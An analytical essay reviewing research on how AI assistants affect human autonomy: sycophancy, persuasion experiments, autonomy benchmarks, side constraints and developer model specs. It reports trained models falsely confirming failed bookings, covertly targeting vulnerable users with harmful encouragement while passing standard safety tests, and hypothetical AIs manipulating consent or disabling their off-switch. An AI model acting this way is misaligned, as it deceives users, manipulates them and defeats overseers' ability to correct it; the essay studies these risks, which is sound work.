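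Some people asked Claude exactly what to text a romantic interest and how many hours to wait before sending it, and came back each time for the next message. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600 conversations, and had adopted a distorted belief in about one in 2,100. They consider these figures a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so.

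In most of these cases the person asked for what she got. Delegation isn't always a loss of autonomy, because someone can have good reasons for letting an assistant write a difficult letter. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. People therefore seem to give lower ratings for a loss of autonomy only if they notice it. This evidence is limited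 because people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained answer.

Other studies also suggest people like answers that agree with them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes research in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, participants in experiments trusted flattering answers more and often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

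It is less clear whether training makes this worse. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. The preference model behaved roughly like a proxy that leaves autonomy out. Autonomy did not fall in this test, but picking the best of 32 answers is far weaker optimisation than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes.

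In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Trivial options

There is much less evidence about AI systems that multiply trivial options, as the nurse's AI did with its forty thousand desk jobs. Sharma and colleagues leave the range of options out of their definition, so by their account even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values.

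*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to measuring these distortions. Part of the test gives an assistant a request with crucial information missing and checks whether it asks for it. An assistant could instead guess, or offer a long list of information for the person to sort through. The 25 models tested scored only 24.2 per cent on average, but the score doesn't show how often they guessed and how often they produced a long list.

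The closest experiment is probably the one in which the Lunar Lander copilot hovered. For assistants in ordinary use, the case for this distortion still rests only on the definitions. Finding it there would be surprising, because developers mostly reward assistants for answers that people like and have little reason to reward them for how many options they leave open.

### Choices that change nothing

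Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a case very like the nurse's ignored vote in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one group of tasks, a user asked for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and during training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A user who chose a flight would then receive a confirmation but have no ticket.

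Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Nobody planned this switch from false confirmation to persuasion. It happened because the more obvious way to get a good rating was blocked. An AI that is not allowed to refuse the nurse has the same incentive to change her mind before she asks.

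This distortion has so far appeared in simulated training and in ordinary software. The Fnac shopping app ignored real users' refusals, but there is no sign that it learned to do so by optimizing a score.

Weaker forms are harder to classify. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that the final say over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over what it does. The people who sent the messages Claude wrote had a formal choice at each step, since they could have rewritten every line, but some said afterwards that the words had not been theirs. A transcript can't easily show whether they lacked control or chose not to use it.

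### Models that learn whom to influence

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model would treat vulnerable people differently. In simulated therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Some rated the model well for encouraging them, and the rest rated it well for sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background information and encourage them, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else.

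The background information usually included signs that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But the effect did not depend on those signs, and would presumably occur with any detail that predicts who rewards bad advice. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding standard safety data did not help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

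In the therapy tasks, a model encouraged wants that people already had. Another group of tasks comes closer to preference shaping, because the users were undecided whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This resembles final reward, in which the person judges the AI after it has influenced them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

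The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what such a reward can teach a model but not how many real people would give ratings like these. Williams and colleagues argue that this number matters less than it seems, because the models learned the behaviour even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users gave such ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

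### Writing assistants with an opinion

AI has changed people's opinions in controlled experiments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, set by the researchers to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good for society. The effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, so it was not just a result of people accepting suggestions to save time. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar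 effect in the other direction. These changes of opinion are small, but few people noticed the cause. Only 10 per cent thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30 per cent thought so when it disagreed.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, of 2,582 people. In the first experiment, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, but not among people who wrote without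 the AI.

The change also occurred among the roughly 30 per cent of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the overall result, because they may differ from the rest in other ways. The study isn't an independent replication of the 2023 experiment, because some researchers worked on both. It also used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured only short-term effects.

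According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones it offers. A person could reject many of those ideas and still spend the whole time thinking about the assistant's suggestions.

### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the change in their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped".

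Warnings have worked better in conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, each instructed to change the participant's mind. Some participants first read a short notice that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Warnings cut this shift by 48 per cent and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable benefit.

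The difference may arise because a chatbot is visibly arguing, so a person who has been warned knows what to resist. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of her own sentence, and she may mistake it for her own thought. The two studies also used different models, topics and warnings, so this explanation needs a direct test. A warning about the AI's stories might remove about half of their effect on the nurse, but it would probably do less if the AI influenced her through the words it suggested for her diary.

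People also often fail to notice when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in four people noticed a chatbot's bias towards certain products when it was not labelled. A warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels raised the share who detected the bias accurately from about 18 to 35 per cent. Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim lowered the share to under 10 per cent.

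Most participants kept their choices after learning about the persuasion. This could mean that the products suited them or, as in Pettigrew's objection about nudges, that the chatbot had changed how they judged their choices.

### How strong the influence is, and how long it lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The AI moved people's political views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. But when the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

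The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from supplying more information faster. This makes it harder to call the AI manipulative, since an honest teacher also gives people facts and arguments. But it matters whether people can check the information, and few could check messages of nearly 300 words that arrive almost instantly.

The studies of writing and conversation show that AI can shape people's opinions, but in all of them the researchers told the AI which views to promote. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training can give a model an incentive to influence people. No study described here has found a deployed assistant reshaping what people want in order to raise its own score.

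Much of the influence fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Influence on moral judgments may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that this effect was still present two weeks later, though only about fifty people took part.

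Fading effects are reassuring after a single conversation, but less so when someone consults an assistant every day. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice on five consecutive days. Several changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than from personalisation. Five days is still very short compared with the years the nurse spends with her assistant.

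### Help that leaves people more capable, or less

Influence can also improve people's thinking. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial with 400 participants in which reflective conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate and just as large two weeks later. Orchinik and Rand also note that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, which is the kind of influence Bob's natural self would welcome.

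An AI can help people get the right answer without making them better at finding it themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false over four weeks. A chatbot corrected their mistakes while they used it, but their unaided accuracy straight afterwards fell by 7.7 percentage points at each step of the study. Accuracy at the start of each new session fell less, so part of the loss may have been tiredness or a brief dependence that wore off between sessions.

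Professionals may lose skills too. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors found these growths less often when they worked without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, the doctors lost a skill they need to notice the AI's mistakes.

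Sharma and colleagues define the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge for herself or act on her values. Applying this definition requires predicting which skills people will need later.

### Measuring autonomy with a language model

Developers who wanted assistants to support autonomy would need a way to score them, and HumanAgencyBench is the most developed attempt described here. GPT-4.1 wrote and vetted 3,000 simulated user messages, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another language model, o3, then graded the assistants' answers. Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. For example, an assistant loses seven points if it gives the solution to a student who asked for guidance without it.

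| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps the user work out the answer | 33.5% |
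| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Scores differed widely between developers. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but the least on avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 for Meta's. Newer models sometimes did worse. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24.

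Companies have since replaced even the newest of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) also finds that models do badly at helping people plan and decide while leaving them in control. The pass rate was 1.7 per cent for avoiding messages that might draw the user into more conversation, and 23.3 per cent for avoiding answers that could encourage social isolation.

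These scores are proxies too, and an AI could satisfy them in distorted ways. The test of value manipulation uses odd preferences, such as liking palindromes, and takes off points if the assistant steers the user towards something conventional like more money. An assistant with a perfect score might help the nurse turn down a good job because its address was not a palindrome, without asking whether she would care about that next week. An assistant could also score well on important decisions by never making a recommendation, even to someone who had thought for months and wanted a frank opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

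It is also unclear whose judgment the grader should match. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The language models agreed with one another more closely, at 0.72 to 0.80. The models may be more careful than the paid participants, or they may make the same mistakes as one another.

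The rates from Claude's conversations depend on a similar grader. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it reported. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

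A general test can also miss an AI that behaves badly with only a few people. Williams and colleagues found that when 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety data made models look better on such tests without making them much less harmful. Another language model could often recognise the bad advice when it read conversations like those used in training, at least when the harm was obvious. But usually only the developer could run that check, because outsiders don't have those conversations.

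## Is a fixed rule safer than a value the AI weighs?

All the measures of autonomy described so far can go wrong when an AI tries hard to raise them. A designer could instead give the AI a different goal and forbid it to treat people in certain ways while pursuing it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such prohibitions side constraints.

In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime will violate many people's rights unless the authorities punish somebody. An official who wants as few violations as possible has a reason to punish a man he knows is innocent. An official who treats rights as side constraints is not allowed to, because the constraints apply to his own actions and not to the total number of violations.

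An AI could face the same choice. Suppose a cult leader is about to manipulate two thousand people. An AI that tries to minimise manipulation could stop him by secretly manipulating a thousand of his likely recruits. An AI with a side constraint against manipulation could only warn them openly, and some of them might join anyway. Nozick thought the constraint should hold even then, because using a person for the greater good harms that person while others benefit. He left open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

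### How each one fails

An AI will override a value it weighs whenever it can gain enough by doing so, and a more capable AI can usually gain more. Suppose the AI at the nurse's clinic subtracts 50 points for steering her away from a new career and adds 1 point for each hour of staff shortage it prevents. If keeping her would prevent 30 hours of shortage, it doesn't steer her. Years later, it has become so good at planning rotas that keeping her would prevent 300 hours, so it steers her, even though its designers never reduced the weight on her autonomy.

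Raising the weight on autonomy would give the AI more reason to produce whatever it counts as autonomy, such as forty thousand desk jobs. A side constraint avoids this because it gives the AI nothing to increase. If the Lunar Lander copilot had followed a rule against overriding a command to land, instead of earning a bonus for empowerment, it would have had no reason to hover. But pilots would also have lost the help that nearly doubled their successful landings.

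An AI can also follow a rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. If the AI may not reject the nurse's application to the ambulance service, it can persuade a human manager to do so. It can also let the only nearby training college close for lack of teachers, because the rule covers only applications. The rule does not remove whatever reason the AI had for keeping her where she is. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of a model's training data, the model similarly learned a different way to get the same ratings.

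Absolute rules are also hard to apply under uncertainty, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. Almost anything an AI tells a person has some small chance of manipulating her, so an AI that had to avoid every such chance could say almost nothing. If it may accept any risk below 1 per cent, it could take a hundred actions just under the limit and have about a 63 per cent chance of manipulating her at least once, assuming the risks are independent. A designer could cap the total risk instead, but the AI would still have to weigh its actions to decide which ones justify using part of that total.

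### A rule that people must agree

For an AI that can change minds, the natural rule seems to be that it may alter what someone wants only with that person's consent. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an AI with a rule like this. A games company builds the AI to run an online world based on the children's series My Little Pony, and the AI's goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. Its designer has forbidden it to upload people into that world, or to alter their minds, without their consent.

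The AI keeps the rule, but it works out what will persuade each person, and nearly everyone eventually agrees to leave their body and live in the game as a pony. As people leave, ordinary society falls apart, which makes staying less attractive for the rest. The rule also protects only beings that fit the AI's definition of a human. When the AI later spreads through space, it takes apart worlds whose inhabitants do not fit that definition.

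The incentive in the story is easy to calculate, although a story is not evidence about real systems. Suppose an AI would gain 100 points if the nurse came to love her present job, and would lose only 1 point by secretly changing her tastes. A consent rule makes the secret change impossible. If she has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a plain request, the expected gain from asking is 20 points. If the AI can raise that chance to 90 per cent by giving up 30 points, its expected gain rises to 60, so it will choose to do that.

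The AI might make her a better offer, which would be harmless. It might also ask her at the end of a terrible shift, or let working conditions in the ambulance service get so bad that giving up her ambition would be a relief.

Adding the word "informed" to the rule blocks some of this. The AI would have to tell her what the change does and whether she could undo it, so it couldn't remove her ambition and call it a relaxation course. But a full account of what a superintelligence expects to happen might be too long for her to read, so somebody has to decide what she hears. One highly relevant fact is that she would be delighted with the result. The AI could make this true of almost any change, so honest information might be the most persuasive thing it could offer.

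Adding "unmanipulated" would rule out asking her after the terrible shift, but it requires a test for manipulation, and every test of legitimate influence described earlier fails in some cases. The word also may not cover the neglected ambulance service, where the AI changed her circumstances and she responded sensibly. A designer could forbid the AI from making people's alternatives worse in order to get their consent. Enforcing that would require knowing how good the alternatives would otherwise have been, which is hard to establish when the AI runs all of them.

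The consent rule is still worth having. It prevents secret changes, which are the easiest to make, and it creates a record that other people can check. Informed consent works reasonably well in medicine, even though doctors know far more than their patients. But a doctor can't work out which sentence would persuade each patient, and patients can ask another doctor. The rule protects people less as the AI becomes more persuasive and independent advice becomes harder to find.

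### Three proposals

Some proposals try to keep autonomy out of the AI's ordinary trade-offs without relying on a single rule. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even an AI that does what people intend will tend to reduce their control over their futures. Such an AI can change people's intentions as well as serve them, and people who consider fewer options are easier to satisfy.

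They therefore want the AI to evaluate agency separately from everything else it optimises. For each action, it would forecast the effect on people's future capacity to choose and act, independently of what they currently intend. A separate evaluation would prevent the AI from reducing the importance of agency by changing the nurse's preferences, which it could do if it had learned that importance from them.

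Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people who receive recommendations from a truthful AI that never coerces them. People's values could still change drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This could happen if other influences push in varying directions while the AI always pushes the same way. If the others push by 10 units a day at random, they typically move a person about 1,000 units in 10,000 days, because most of the pushes cancel out. An AI that pushes by 1 unit a day in one direction moves her 10,000 units in the same time. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard-coded limits on how much an AI may influence values.

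Separation prevents trade-offs only if the designer sets a limit, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh a fixed penalty. The evaluator also needs a definition of agency, and a slightly wrong definition would make the limit slightly wrong. Mitelut and colleagues expect AI systems to do more and more of this evaluation because people will not be able to. If the AI proposing an action also forecasts its effects, it has an incentive to make the forecast favourable. Mitelut and colleagues also acknowledge that modelling the future agency of many people would take a lot of computation.

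The post *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes that everyone periodically rate their own sense of freedom from 1 to 10, and that a superintelligence try to raise the total, giving more weight to older people up to a certain age. It argues that people feel free when they can live by their values, so the feeling sums up values that nobody could list.

The post adds restrictions to this goal. The AI may never answer a question untruthfully, and it may never do certain things, such as separating loved ones without their consent, whatever the benefit. Anyone who does not vote, or votes under coercion, could count as zero. The AI should also avoid lowering anyone's score unless other people gain several times as much.

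The last restriction shows that even a heavy weight can give a person little protection. If losses count ten times as much as gains, the AI could take one person from 10 to 1 as long as the rest gained 90 points in total, which would only require ninety people to answer one point higher. Only the list of forbidden acts could protect her, and only if it included what the AI planned to do.

The honesty rule is meant to stop the AI from drugging people or putting them in a simulation where they feel free, since they could always ask whether it had. But people who suspect nothing have no reason to ask. The post concedes that the AI might manipulate people's feelings or votes, and that it might find ways around the restrictions. One commenter adds that people asked how free they feel may really report how satisfied they are, in which case the nurse in the opening scene would probably give a 9.

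Heitzig and Potham briefly consider letting an AI pursue some other goal on the condition that long-term human power, as they measure it, never declines over time or falls below its starting level. They warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. If an earthquake destroys the nurse's town, people lose power whatever the AI does, so every available action breaks the rule and the rule cannot help the AI choose between them. A ban on any decline is especially strict because even a temporary gain raises the minimum that the AI must maintain. An AI that expected this might avoid giving people help that it could not keep up forever.

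Nozick's constraints avoid the difficulty because they concern the AI's own acts. An AI can always refrain from lying, even when it cannot keep a town powerful. A designer could restate the floor so that the AI must never leave people with less power than they would have had if it had done nothing. The AI would then always be allowed to do nothing, even while the college closes. Either version would prevent severe disempowerment if the measure were roughly right. Neither would detect a change in the nurse's tastes, since goal-attainment power does not depend on which goals people actually have.

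### What developers write today

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both mix firm rules with values to weigh.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules in the January 2026 text of *Claude’s Constitution*. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen values that Claude has to weigh against one another. Autonomy is one of the weighed values. One prohibition is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’*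 (2026).

These prohibitions are side constraints in Nozick's sense. They restrict what Claude does and don't require it to stop others from doing the same things, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Anthropic intends them for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing something prohibited, and leaves less certain cases to judgment. That is a sensible way to handle small risks. But an AI that gradually took over running the nurse's town, with everyone's approval, might never face a flagrant case.

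Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people's views by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic considers that a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles the idea of making the AI tell the nurse in advance why it is showing her a story, and it would catch the gloomy stories at bedtime. It is less likely to catch an influence that the AI itself considers innocent. Anthropic does not absolutely prohibit dishonesty, but it comes close to doing so.

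OpenAI reorganised its rules in October 2026 around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to what people intend.

The rules have different ranks. Users can't override root-level rules, but they can explicitly override user-level ones, and guidelines are weaker still. OpenAI also has "red-line principles", which commit the company as well as guide the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included not allowing anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the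 red lines unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a related commitment never to use the company's own hidden instructions to ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

The new text addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. An AI that followed this guidance could not use a prediction that the nurse would consent as grounds for retraining her tastes. It could still influence her decision by choosing which considerations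 to raise.

OpenAI has also added a note that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which would cover the AI that persuades a manager to reject the nurse. Mowshowitz likes several of the changes but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

One commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer because, as they describe it, it simply trains models to obey orders. On this view, an AI with long-term goals might conclude that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good, even if it has hard constraints. An AI that only follows its current instructions would lack that reason to subvert oversight.

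This is a serious argument about keeping an AI under control, but obedience mainly protects whoever gives the orders. A purely obedient AI would help the nurse's employer steer her, and would run her whole life if she asked it to. OpenAI's rules go beyond obedience partly for this reason. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to judge instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

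Both companies write a document and train a model towards it. They cannot program a side constraint in directly, so even an absolute prohibition becomes a learned tendency that may fail. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

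### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Designers will probably leave something out whether they use rules or weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about how an AI depletes whatever its proxy omits, and they also study two remedies and a combination of them.

The earlier illustration can show their results. In it, worthwhile options, the effect of choices and independence share 12 units, and true value is the base-2 logarithm of the product of the three amounts. A person starts with 6 units of options, 4 of effect and 2 of independence.

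| Safeguard | Options | Effect | Independence | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5.58 |
| None; the proxy omits independence | 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 1.82 |
| Limited impact | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5.64 |
| Updating, with a check in time | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.81 |
| Updating, with a check too late | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 4.05 |
| Limited impact and updating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |

With limited impact, the robot is not allowed to change any attribute that its proxy omits, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table, the AI must leave independence at 2, so it can only balance options against effect, and the person ends up slightly better off.

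Holding constant whatever the designers forgot stops the AI from depleting it, but the AI can't easily hold constant something it hasn't been told exists. Researchers have therefore tried limiting changes to the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein propose penalising the AI for making the world differ from how it would have been without the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. It could also discourage useful changes along with harmful ones.

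Limiting an AI's impact does not stop it from adding trivial options. The result assumes that the proxy correctly measures the attributes it includes. An AI that mistakes desks for worthwhile options breaks that assumption, and it could add forty thousand desks without changing anything else.

With updating, a person checks the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because before the first check the robot could make a tiny gain in the proxy by destroying a vast amount of an attribute that the proxy omits. In the worst case, then, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

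The person's prospects improve if the AI is efficient, which roughly means that it takes from one attribute only what it uses to raise another. She should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the starting state these are independence and effect, because they are scarcest. The AI moves resources to them from options, and she gains if she checks in time. If the AI works too fast for her to react, it removes nearly all her options and leaves her worse off than at the start. The proof therefore requires the AI to change the world slowly compared with how often people check.

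Neither remedy reaches the best state alone, but the two together do. At each step, the person includes the attributes that currently add the most and the least value, and the AI holds everything else constant. In the table, those attributes are independence and options, so the AI evens them out, leaves effect at 4 and reaches the best state in one step.

Updating lets people correct trivial options and ignored votes once they notice them. It does not prevent preference shaping, because the proof assumes that what the person truly values never changes. After years of nudging, the nurse would find nothing to correct at any check. She also has to know which part of her autonomy is scarcest, and her own independence is probably the hardest part for her to judge.

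### Using several measures at once

An AI could be required to satisfy several imperfect measures at once. When the AI altered the ballot by secretly redirecting every vote for a newspaper or for its own replacement, counting the options did not detect the change, but goal-attainment power fell by half. The AI could not have altered the ballot if it had been required to keep every measure at the level an honest ballot would give. Averaging the measures would be a weaker safeguard, since the AI could offset a fall in one by raising another.

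Requiring an action to pass every measure blocks any distortion that at least one of them detects. It misses distortions that all of them overlook, and none of the five measures applied to the ballot would detect a change in what voters want. Suppose three measures each miss 20 per cent of harmful actions. Only 0.8 per cent would get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 20 per cent may do so if the measures miss the same actions. Even 0.8 per cent may be too many if the AI searches for exceptions, because 8,000 out of a million harmful actions would pass and the AI needs to find only one.

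More measures also mean more false alarms. If five measures each independently block 10 per cent of harmless actions, together they will block about 41 per cent. Designers might then loosen the measures, or let the AI weigh them against one another, and so lose much of the protection. A few measures that fail for different reasons are probably better than many similar ones. A survey of residents, an audit with test votes and a comparison with people who do not use the AI would be a reasonable start.

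### Letting people revise the measure

All these remedies work better if people can replace the measure when it proves wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective. But an AI that judges a new measure by its current one will tend to oppose the change, like the AI in Heitzig and Potham's example that disables its destroy button. Here a side constraint has a clear advantage over a weighed value, because the constraint does not depend on the AI's estimate of how much good it is doing.

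*Freedom Is All We Need* takes the opposite approach. People could change their values, but the superintelligence would prevent anyone from creating another with a different objective. The post argues that a misaligned superintelligence with no rivals could wait centuries before turning on humanity. But if reported feelings of freedom turned out to be a poor measure, nobody could replace it.

Current developers do protect the ability to make revisions. Anthropic lists undermining human oversight of AI among its seven absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI's new Spec has a section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. It is less clear who makes the revisions. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic does not state who is in charge of changes or who has to approve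 them.

People who can repair a rule can also weaken it. OpenAI had a root-level rule that models should control their side effects. In October 2026, the company moved the rule to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although the answer he got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The power to revise a bad measure keeps it from becoming permanent, but the AI may already have shaped what the people with that power want. As a partial protection, some reviewers could live without the AI's advice, like the group in a drug trial that doesn't get the drug. They might notice that everyone else had stopped wanting to be a paramedic. This would work only if enough people were willing to do it and the AI did not influence them through their friends.
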